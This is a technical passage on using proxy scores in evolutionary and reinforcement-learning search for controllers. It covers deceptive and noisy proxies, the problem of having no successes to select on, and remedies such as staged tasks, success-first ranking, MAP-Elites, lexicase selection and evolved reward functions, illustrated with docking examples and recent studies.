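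Altenberg (1995) recommended a related statistic for predicting a genetic algorithm's performance from a limited sample. It records the whole distribution of offspring fitness for parents at each fitness level, because performance depends on how often parents produce exceptional offspring, and the average fitness of offspring may reveal little about that.

The designer learns little from this comparison if every mutant fails. If all 1,000 mutants from each group fail, each group's chance of success could still be anything up to 0.3%. The designer could extrapolate from near misses, but the answer depends heavily on how rare extreme mutants are. In the earlier example, a parent that arrives at 0.6 m/s has a 0.003% chance of a successful child if mutations follow a normal distribution. With a Laplace distribution of the same standard deviation, the chance is 0.17%, about 55 times as high.

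The test also covers only one generation. In the ten-bit example with the narrow path, the all-zeros string is farther from the goal than any other, so under random bit flips its children are the least likely to succeed. Yet a search that starts there and adds ones from the left reaches the goal in ten steps. A designer who tested only the children would wrongly reject the score. Testing several generations would reveal the path but require many more episodes.

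### Known successes and easier tasks

Sometimes a working policy already exists, such as a recorded flight by a human pilot or a hand-written controller. The designer can then check whether the proxy ranks it above known failures. For docking, this check shows that closest approach is a flawed proxy, because it ranks a docked craft below a fly-by.

A deceptive proxy can pass this test, as the trap function would. The designer can look for deception by damaging the working controller a little at a time and checking whether the score falls as its flying gets worse. But this check covers only policies near the known solution, and a search may approach that solution from a different direction.

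*EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) evolves reward functions for training a robot to cross a crowd, and tests these proxies automatically on stored behaviour. The first stage uses 100 recorded scenes with ten robot trajectories each. At every moment, it compares the candidate reward's ranking of the trajectories with a ranking from fixed rules, which put success above progress and progress above collision. The comparison takes only minutes of processor time per generation because it doesn't require training a policy. However, the rules assume that progress towards the goal is good, so a reward that led robots into a dead end would pass.

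A designer can also make the task easier until some policies succeed, then measure how well the proxy tracks success on the easier version. For docking, the craft could start 20 m away instead of 120 m. The result may not carry over to the full task, since the same distance score worked on one of the two maze maps and failed on the other.

It can also be hard to judge which task is easier. Wang, Bing and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Based on Self-Supervised Task Representation Learning*, trained simulated robot arms to reach a point, push an object, or pick one up and place it. The agent succeeded in 86% of attempts at reaching and 100% at each of the other two tasks, although reaching looks easiest because the arm has to reach an object before moving it. Agents had also done badly at reaching in an earlier version of the benchmark, and Wang and colleagues suspected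 the reward function or unsuitable training settings. A poor result on the simplest version of a task may therefore be a poor guide to results on harder ones.

### When some episodes succeed

Once there are a few successes, the designer can measure how often a high score is misleading. Zhang and colleagues define the high-progress failure rate as the share of episodes with progress above 0.8 that still fail:

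$$\mathrm{HPF} = \Pr(\text{failure} \mid \Psi > 0.8).$$

One study compared three measures of progress on episodes from partly trained web agents. The first rewarded visible activity, such as clicking and filling in forms. The second used a language model to score progress from the displayed page. The third counted subgoals completed according to the site's underlying database. Episodes that scored highly on the third measure failed much less often than those that scored highly on the other two. The third measure was also well calibrated, so a score of 0.7 meant roughly a 70% chance of success. The activity measure gave high scores to many failures, and the language model gave high scores to pages that looked right but had wrong data behind them.

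Training with the database measure also produced a higher success rate (58.7%) than rewarding only completed tasks (42.6%). Before the first success, the failure rate among episodes scoring above 0.8 can't be used to compare proxies. Every episode so far has failed, so the rate is 100% for any proxy that gives at least one episode a score above 0.8.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, derived what a proxy is worth under a simple training method: record many episodes, keep the successful ones and train the policy to imitate their actions. Suppose the designer instead keeps episodes that pass a proxy test. The gain in true success from changing the action in a given state then compares with the gain from using true success as follows:

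$$\frac{\text{gain using the proxy}}{\text{gain using true success}} = \frac{\mathrm{CV}_{\text{proxy}}}{\mathrm{CV}_{\text{true}}}\times\mathrm{Corr}.$$

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of the chance of passing a test across the available actions, divided by the average chance. It measures how sharply the test separates actions. The correlation measures alignment, which is whether actions that do better on the proxy also do better on the real task.

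In one of Russo's examples, a policy chooses equally often between two actions with success rates of 49.5% and 50.5%. Imitating the successful episodes raises the overall success rate from 50% to only 50.005%. If the actions passed a proxy test 20% and 60% of the time, respectively, imitating the episodes that pass would raise the success rate to 50.25%. This gain is 50 times as large because the coefficient of variation across the two actions is 0.5 for the proxy and 0.01 for true success. If the proxy's pass rates were swapped, the success rate would fall to 49.75%.

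Russo also gives an example showing that, when success means exceeding a threshold, a stricter threshold is not always closer to the real goal. The policy chooses among 100 actions. One reliably earns about 0.9 points, while the other 99 average 0.5 but usually earn close to 0 or 1. At a threshold of 0.8, the reliable action passes about 92% of the time, and a typical volatile one about 30%. At 0.99, the figures are about 1.5% and 6%, so imitation favours the volatile actions and average performance falls.

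The theorem assumes that success is possible from every state, however rare it may be. Even then, a designer who has seen no successes can measure how sharply the proxy separates actions but not whether it is aligned. The Price equation leads to a similar result for evolutionary search. The relative change in the average chance of a successful child, $q$, due to selection is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,q)}{\bar w\,\bar q} = \mathrm{Corr}(w,q)\;\mathrm{CV}(w)\;\mathrm{CV}(q).$$

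The designer can observe the spread in the number of children, $\mathrm{CV}(w)$, in any generation. Breeding from fewer parents increases this spread, which increases the gain if the correlation is positive and the damage if it is negative.

### Checking early scores against later ones

If a full evaluation takes too long to run on every candidate, a designer can check whether a shorter evaluation ranks candidates in the same order. After its tests on stored trajectories, EvoNav trains a small policy for 8,000 steps with each reward function, and in its last stage it trains full policies for ten million steps.

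Zhao and colleagues planned to compare the rankings from successive stages, treating a rank correlation above 0.5 as a sign that the early stages were useful. Instead, they report that the candidates' performance had a similar distribution in all three stages, and a nearly identical one in the last two. Similar distributions do not show that the rankings agree. If the ranking of eight candidates were reversed but the set of scores stayed the same, the distribution would be identical and the rank correlation would be −1. EvoNav also rewrites the reward functions between rounds, so the later stages do not test the same candidates. Even a correlation of 0.5 would be weak evidence with eight candidates, because unrelated rankings reach it about one time in ten.

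The final results are better evidence for the early stages. A policy trained with a hand-designed reward crossed the crowd in 89.4% of test episodes. Using only EvoNav's first stage raised this to 90.1%, adding the second raised it to 92.9%, and the full system reached 93.2%. Most of the improvement came before full training, but the robot already succeeded in most episodes with the hand-designed reward, so we can infer little from this about a search that has never produced a success.

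Another check is to test programs on new episodes, which shows whether an improvement in the score is more than luck. *EliteTable* (Farmer, 2026) reports 60 searches in which a language model wrote and revised control programs, ten on each of six standard tasks. Each search lasted ten generations and ranked programs by their average reward over the same ten episodes. Farmer then tested each generation's winner on 100 new episodes. The table gives the median results on those episodes for the first and last winners.

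| Task | Target | First winner | Last winner | Searches that improved | Searches that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole (CartPole) | 475 | 500.0 | 500.0 | 0 of 10 (all tied) | 10 of 10 |
| Driving up a hill (MountainCar) | −110 | −119.2 | −107.1 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Swinging up a two-part arm (Acrobot) | −100 | −94.8 | −101.5 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) | 200 | −39.0 | 214.0 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
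| Walking on two legs (BipedalWalker) | 300 | −39.3 | −7.7 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Racing a car (CarRacing) | 900 | 206.7 | 691.8 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

On the Acrobot task, the winners' median score in the ten selection episodes rose from −82.0 to −74.6, but scores on new episodes fell in six of the ten searches. The rise was therefore not evidence of better control. Some winners may have had lucky scores or suited the ten selection episodes unusually well. The result does not establish that the search made the programs worse, because six declines in ten are about what chance would produce.

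The walking and racing programs improved on new episodes in every search, so luck does not explain their gains, but none reached its target. With no successes in ten searches, the chance that another search of the same length would succeed could still be as high as 26%. The average walking score of −7.7 is also ambiguous. Completing the course earns about 300 points and falling subtracts 100, so a robot that stands still can score about the same as one that covers nearly a third of the course and then falls.

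## Changing what is selected

More generations of the same selection may not get those walking programs to the end of the course. The designer can instead change the task, how selection ranks policies and picks parents, or even what the search evolves. These remedies differ mainly in their prerequisites, and several require the success that the search has not yet produced.

### Staged tasks and easier starts

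A designer can keep success as the fitness and make it easier to achieve. In staged fitness, the search begins with a relaxed test and tightens it as policies start to pass. In the earlier example of docking craft that average 1.0 m/s at the 10 m line, about 23 in 1,000 pass a limit of 0.8 m/s, but practically none meet the real limit of 0.2 m/s. Suppose the search breeds only from those 23 and then lowers the limit each generation so that about 2% pass. After three rounds, the average speed is about 0.28 m/s, and more than one craft in five meets the real limit. (This assumes, as before, that mutation changes speed by a normally distributed amount.)

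The designer can also keep the test the same and change the starting conditions. A craft that starts 11 m from the target and drifts toward it at 0.1 m/s docks after ten seconds if its policy does nothing. As the success rate rises, the designer moves the start farther out and raises the starting speed. If one of these changes is too large, every policy fails and the bootstrap problem returns.

Both methods measure completion of some version of the task, so the designer doesn't have to weigh distance against speed. The last stage is the task itself. But the designer has to know which versions lead to the full task. Enlarging the docking zone, for example, can favour craft that are too slow to arrive in time.

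A language model can supply some of this knowledge. In *InterEvolve* (Xu, Bian and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote reward programs for a simulated humanoid robot that pushes, carries, tips and kicks boxes. Each program divides a task into stages, such as approaching the box and then lifting it, and gives each stage its own reward and a condition for moving on. The robot succeeded in 86.5% of episodes across eight families of tasks, but in only 44.7% when every program had to use a single stage. The stages follow one another within an episode, so this comparison supports breaking a task into steps but does not test changing the fitness between generations.

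### Putting success first

Success-first ranking orders policies by success rate and uses the proxy only to break ties. If $s_i$ is the success rate of policy $i$ and $F_i$ is its proxy score, policy $i$ outranks policy $j$ when

$$s_i > s_j, \quad\text{or}\quad s_i = s_j \text{ and } F_i > F_j.$$

Ranking every craft that docks above every craft that only flies by adds almost no computation, because the simulator can record success anyway. It also fixes one fault of ranking by closest approach alone, which can score a fly-by as highly as a docking. An evolution strategy can use the same order if it weights perturbations by rank.

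If every policy fails, however, all success rates are zero and success-first ranking gives the same order as the proxy. In the earlier example of fly-bys and braking craft, a population of 100 had about a one-in-three chance of ever producing a docking. Success-first ranking would keep a policy that docked instead of discarding it, but it would not make the first docking more likely.

A success gate also keeps success separate from the score. For example, a research agent that looks for docking controllers with low fuel use might have to reject any controller that docks in fewer than 80% of test episodes. Suppose the score were instead the success rate minus the share of fuel used. A controller that docks 60% of the time on 10% of its fuel would score 0.5 and beat one that docks 85% of the time on 40% of its fuel, which would score 0.45. The gate would reject the first controller no matter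 how little fuel it used.

The gate needs enough episodes to be reliable. A controller with a true success rate of 75% passes an 80% gate about 41% of the time over 20 episodes, but only about 6% of the time over 200. Until a controller reaches the required rate, none pass the gate, so the search needs another way to choose parents. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem in their docking search by reserving only half the places among the survivors for certified designs, so uncertified ones could keep breeding.

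### Archives of different behaviours

Quality-diversity methods try to find a good example of each of many different behaviours. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. It divides the possible behaviours into a grid and keeps the best policy found so far in each cell. At each step, the program picks a policy from a random occupied cell, runs a mutated copy of it and finds the cell that matches the copy's behaviour. It stores the copy there if the cell is empty or if the copy scores higher than the current occupant.

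For docking, the grid could have 12 bands for closest approach and 10 for the speed at that moment. A fly-by would then compete only with other fast, close passes, so it could not displace a craft that had braked. As with novelty search, the designer needs to know that speed matters but not how much weight to give it.

The drawback is that the search spreads its effort over the whole grid. Suppose that all 120 cells are occupied and only one contains a policy that could produce a success. That policy brings the craft to the 10 m line at 0.4 m/s, and each of its children has a 2.3% chance of docking, so the search needs about 5,300 evaluations on average to produce a success. If the designer adds three angles with ten bands each, the grid grows to 120,000 cells and the average rises to about 5.3 million evaluations.

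Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber AI Labs introduced in 2019, applies the idea to moments within an episode. It saves the simulator's state when the agent reaches a new cell, then later restores a saved state and explores from there. For example, the braking craft that ran out of time 15 m from the target could resume from that point and dock by coasting for 50 seconds. The archive therefore provides easier starting points without a designer choosing them.

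Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the Atari game in which every version of the ES that Conti and colleagues tested had scored zero. It works best with a simulator that can restore a saved state. It finds a sequence of actions that succeeded once, so a second stage of training has to turn this into a policy that works under new conditions.

### Lexicase selection

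Lexicase selection keeps several objectives separate instead of adding them up. To choose one parent, the program does the following:

1. It puts the objectives in a random order and starts with the whole population as candidates.
2. It keeps only the candidates with the best score on the first objective.
3. It repeats this with each objective in turn until one candidate is left or the objectives run out. If several candidates remain, it picks one at random.

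Because the order changes for every parent, a policy that is best on one objective can reproduce even if its overall score is poor. But how the designer scores each objective matters. Suppose a docking search uses distance and speed as its objectives and has these three policies.

| Policy | Closest approach | Speed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Fly-by | 0.5 m | 3 m/s |
| Braking craft | 15 m | 0.1 m/s |
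| Idle craft | 120 m | 0 m/s |

The fly-by wins if distance comes first, and the idle craft wins if speed comes first, so the braking craft never becomes a parent. The designer can fix this by treating all speeds up to 0.2 m/s as equal. The braking and idle craft then tie on speed and distance breaks the tie, so the braking craft becomes the parent half the time.

Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, used lexicase selection to challenge the case for abandoning objectives. In their deceptive maze, the robot earns a reward at each step for moving closer to the goal. As with other rewards of this kind, the total depends only on where the robot starts and finishes. Boldi and colleagues divided the map into regions and added up the rewards for each region separately:

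$$R_i = \sum_{t \in S_i} r_t.$$

Here $S_i$ is the set of steps the robot spent in region $i$. The regional totals still add up to the old score, but selection compares them one at a time. Suppose one robot gains 80 units by driving into a dead end. A second loses 30 units by going around a wall in the north and then gains 20 in the east, where no other robot has been. The second robot's overall score is −10, but it becomes a parent whenever the east comes first in the random order. If the north comes first, it loses to robots that never went there and so score zero in that region.

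Boldi and colleagues compared lexicase selection with MAP-Elites, using the same number of evaluations for each. Lexicase selection found the best solution to the deceptive maze sooner. With the board divided into 16 or 64 regions, it also did better at finding a knight's tour, a path on which a chess knight visits every square exactly once. On a non-deceptive version of the maze, where the aim was to reach many different places with little energy, MAP-Elites generally explored more.

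Like the waypoint experiment, these results suggest that the hard maze is a problem for a particular score, not for objectives in general. Dividing the map into regions still requires the robot's position, as novelty search did, but Boldi and colleagues also propose dividing the episode by time, which does not.

### Fitness-uniform selection

*Fitness Uniform Optimization* (Hutter and Legg, 2006) presents a method that keeps low-scoring candidates in use without describing their behaviour. The method picks a random value between the lowest and highest fitness in the population and breeds from the candidate whose fitness is nearest to it. A candidate with an unusual score is therefore more likely to become a parent than one that shares its score with many others. Hutter and Legg reason that the search needs to find only one excellent candidate, so the population as a whole doesn't have to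 become fitter.

Fitness-uniform selection helps when the score is deceptive, as in the five-bit trap. Ordinary selection fills the population with strings of zeros, whose children succeed 0.03% of the time. Fitness-uniform selection picks each of the five scores that a failing string can have equally often. If the population contains strings with each score, the average chance of a successful child is 2.2%, about 68 times as high. The method also stops the decline in the example with fly-bys and braking craft. Each type has its own fitness value, so each supplies half the parents, and the average chance of a docking stays at 0.5% instead of falling to 0.036% within three generations.

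The method depends on the scale of the score. Suppose one craft in a docking search strays and scores 800 m, while all the others come within 120 m of the target. The stray craft becomes the parent about 42% of the time, because no other score lies between 120 and 800 m. The designer can prevent this by capping or rescaling the distance.

Fitness is also a poor measure of behaviour, which is why novelty search did badly when Lehman and Stanley used the fitness score as its behaviour description. If every policy has the same score, fitness-uniform selection picks at random. Hutter and Legg tested it on an artificial deceptive problem and on combinatorial problems such as the travelling salesman problem, so their results are only indirect evidence about controllers.

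### Evolving the reward instead of the policy

A two-level search evolves reward functions. A language model writes a reward program, a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a policy with it, and the trained policy's true success rate becomes the reward program's fitness. The search looks for

$$R^* = \arg\max_R\, F(\pi_R),$$

where $\pi_R$ is the policy trained with reward $R$ and $F$ is its success rate. The proxy still guides the policy's learning, but it no longer decides what survives. A reward for closest approach might train a fly-by policy, which would never dock, so that reward would get a fitness of zero. The learner sees every step, so the reward program can also use potential-based shaping.

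In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) evolved each reward together with a second program that determines what the policy observes. Each search tested 30 such pairs and kept them in a MAP-Elites archive, arranged by the number of observations and the complexity of the reward code. In the hardest of their three grid tasks, an agent had to complete subgoals in order across several rooms. The best pair reached 76% success during the search and 85% when retrained for longer. Evolving only the reward gave 1%, because the standard observations did not show how objects were related.

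The search was much less reliable than its best result suggests. When Jaswal and colleagues ran it five times on this task, two runs reached 76% and 69%, but the other three stayed below 10%. With so few runs, the true share of searches that do well could be from about 5% to 85%. On an easier grid task, all five runs reached at least 97%. Each search took one to three hours on a graphics processor for the grid tasks and six to seven hours for simulated robots.

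Xu and colleagues used one controller for every reward. It was already trained on recordings of people handling objects and can respond to a new reward without further training. A language model revised the structure of each reward program, and CMA-ES tuned its numbers. An episode counted as a success only if the behaviour met every criterion in a fixed set. The table gives averages over the eight task families.

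| Reward | Criteria met | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (robot stands still) | 49.1% | 0% |
| Written by a person, then tuned | 75.2% | 18.0% |
| Language model's first attempt, then tuned | 82.5% | 34.6% |
| Evolved over four rounds of revision | 95.6% | 86.5% |

In the harder families, such as tipping a box onto a new face or pushing it around an obstacle, tuned but unrevised programs succeeded at most a quarter of the time. Evolution raised the success rate in each of these families above 70%, using about two GPU-hours per family. The method relies on the controller already having the necessary skills. Kicking a box to a mark remained the hardest task because the training data included few kicks.

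The share of criteria met is itself a proxy, since a robot can meet half of them by standing still. Fixing one criterion can also temporarily break another. Between the second and third rounds, the share met rose from 92.6% to 93.1% while success fell from 76.8% to 73.6%.

### The bootstrap problem one level up

A two-level search also has no basis for selection if every reward in the first round trains a policy that never succeeds, because all the rewards then have a fitness of zero. If one reward program in 50 leads to any success, the chance that none of 30 candidates does is $0.98^{30}$, or about 55%. With 80 candidates it is still about 20%. Each of those failures also takes a whole training run instead of a single episode.

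In *R2E*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) evolved rewards for 14 robot tasks, usually testing 80 rewards per search in five rounds of 16. In one task, two robot hands had to lift a pot by its handles and move it to a target position. Every reward in the first round scored zero, so the search's list of its five best rewards contained only failures.

The language model read the code and training results of these failures and wrote a different kind of reward, with one bonus for moving the pot upwards while it was still low and another for keeping both hands equally close to their handles. This reward worked, and later rounds refined it. Selection could not favour any candidate when every score was zero, so the progress came from how the model wrote new ones. Random changes to a network's weights are not informed by code and training results in this way. However, Chang and colleagues chose this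 search to illustrate their method, and one case cannot show how often a language model would make progress when every score is zero.

The experiments on grid tasks help separate the benefit of feedback from the benefit of trying more rewards. When Jaswal and colleagues had the model write 30 independent pairs without feedback for the hardest task, the trained policies succeeded 0.8% of the time on average. Even the best pair did far worse than the 76% that evolution reached, although that figure comes from the most successful of the five searches.

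*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) evolved the robot's control program directly, using the program's success rate as the fitness. Its language model also received a detailed record of each failed attempt. For example, when a robot repeatedly failed to reach a radio on a table, the record showed that the planner was rejecting its destination for being too close to the table's edge, which a success rate of zero would not have revealed. The model then changed the program to approach from other directions.

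In a task that involved pushing a plate to a stove, the best program's success rate rose from 0% to 80% in one round of evolution. Ordinary debugging without evolution had already reached 58%, so the increase overstates what evolution added. Evolution's contribution is clearer in a task that involved putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. With Claude Opus 5, debugging left the success rate at 0%, and evolution raised it to 42%. With the newer Claude Opus 5.5, debugging alone reached 100%. When Lu and colleagues used an older model, some tasks stayed at 0% even with evolution, so the quality of the proposed changes can matter more than how the search selects among them.

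### Scores that learn from real outcomes

Liu and colleagues proposed a system to replace frozen surrogate models. A language model writes the surrogates as programs, and the search refits and replaces them as real results arrive. The search favours surrogates that rank the best known designs near the top, even if they predict other designs less accurately. It uses the surrogates only to choose which designs get a real evaluation, and a design must pass that evaluation before it can become a parent. The search also tests some designs that were not chosen this way, in case the surrogates all make the same mistake.

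They tested this on five engineering problems, including battery charging and managing network traffic. The search with evolving surrogates needed 59.1% fewer real evaluations on average than a search without surrogates to get nearly the same improvement, although the saving ranged from 17% to 83%. When they stopped evolving the surrogates, the final improvement fell by 13% on the network problem and by 34% on an optical one. In these problems, valid designs could receive different scores from the start. If every real evaluation recorded only that a craft had failed to dock, refitting the surrogates would not help predict which failures were closer to success.

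Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, learn a reward for intermediate steps by comparing successful episodes with failed ones. Let $w^+(s,a)$ be how often successful episodes include action $a$ in state $s$ at a given step, and let $w^-(s,a)$ be the same for failed episodes. The reward is

$$r(s,a) = r_{\text{success}}(s) + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}_\beta\!\left(\log\frac{w^+(s,a)}{w^-(s,a)}\right).$$

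The first term is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term, and the clip keeps the logarithm between $-\beta$ and $\beta$. If an action appears in 30% of successes and 3% of failures, the logarithm is about 2.3, so the policy receives a reward for taking it. In practice, the ratio is estimated by a classifier trained to distinguish successful episodes from failed ones.

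Tsao and colleagues proved that in a task with predictable transitions, any policy that maximises this reward also maximises success. Using the reward roughly doubled the speed of fine-tuning a large pretrained robot policy by reinforcement learning. Unlike potential-based shaping rewards, it does not cancel out when added up over an episode, so an evolutionary search could also use it.

Before the first success, however, $w^+$ is zero everywhere, and the formula sets the second term to its minimum, $-\lambda\beta$, at every step. Every policy then scores $-\lambda\beta H$ over an episode of $H$ steps, so the search cannot rank them. The method needs some successes to learn from, so it helps to start from a policy that sometimes succeeds.

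### Matching the remedy to the fault

If the proxy is misspecified, true success has to affect which candidates survive. Once some policies succeed, success-first ranking or a gate can do this with little extra computation. Before that, a two-level search can reject a reward that trains policies to do the wrong thing, if at least one other reward leads to some success. A designer who knows which condition is missing can also make it a separate lexicase objective or another dimension of an archive. These remedies all depend on a sound test of success, so the search still needs checks for exploits.

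If the proxy is deceptive, the search has to keep breeding from policies that score poorly on it. MAP-Elites and lexicase selection can do this if the designer knows which differences in behaviour matter. Fitness-uniform selection needs less knowledge, but has less evidence that it works for control. If the steps to the goal are known, staged tasks or easier starts are more direct. Success-first ranking does not help until the search has escaped the deception by some other means.

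If the proxy is noisy, the designer needs better measurements. Jaswal and colleagues scored each candidate by training three policies with it, and the best candidate for a robot-arm task had a success rate of 67%. When they trained ten new policies with that candidate, the average was 45%, which suggests that its original score was partly luck. Xu and colleagues guarded against this by comparing programs from the same starting conditions. They also ran the leading candidate and the current best three times each, and replaced the current best only if the improvement was larger than the noise. Testing each candidate from one starting position halved the computing time but lowered the final success rate from 86.5% to 68.4%.
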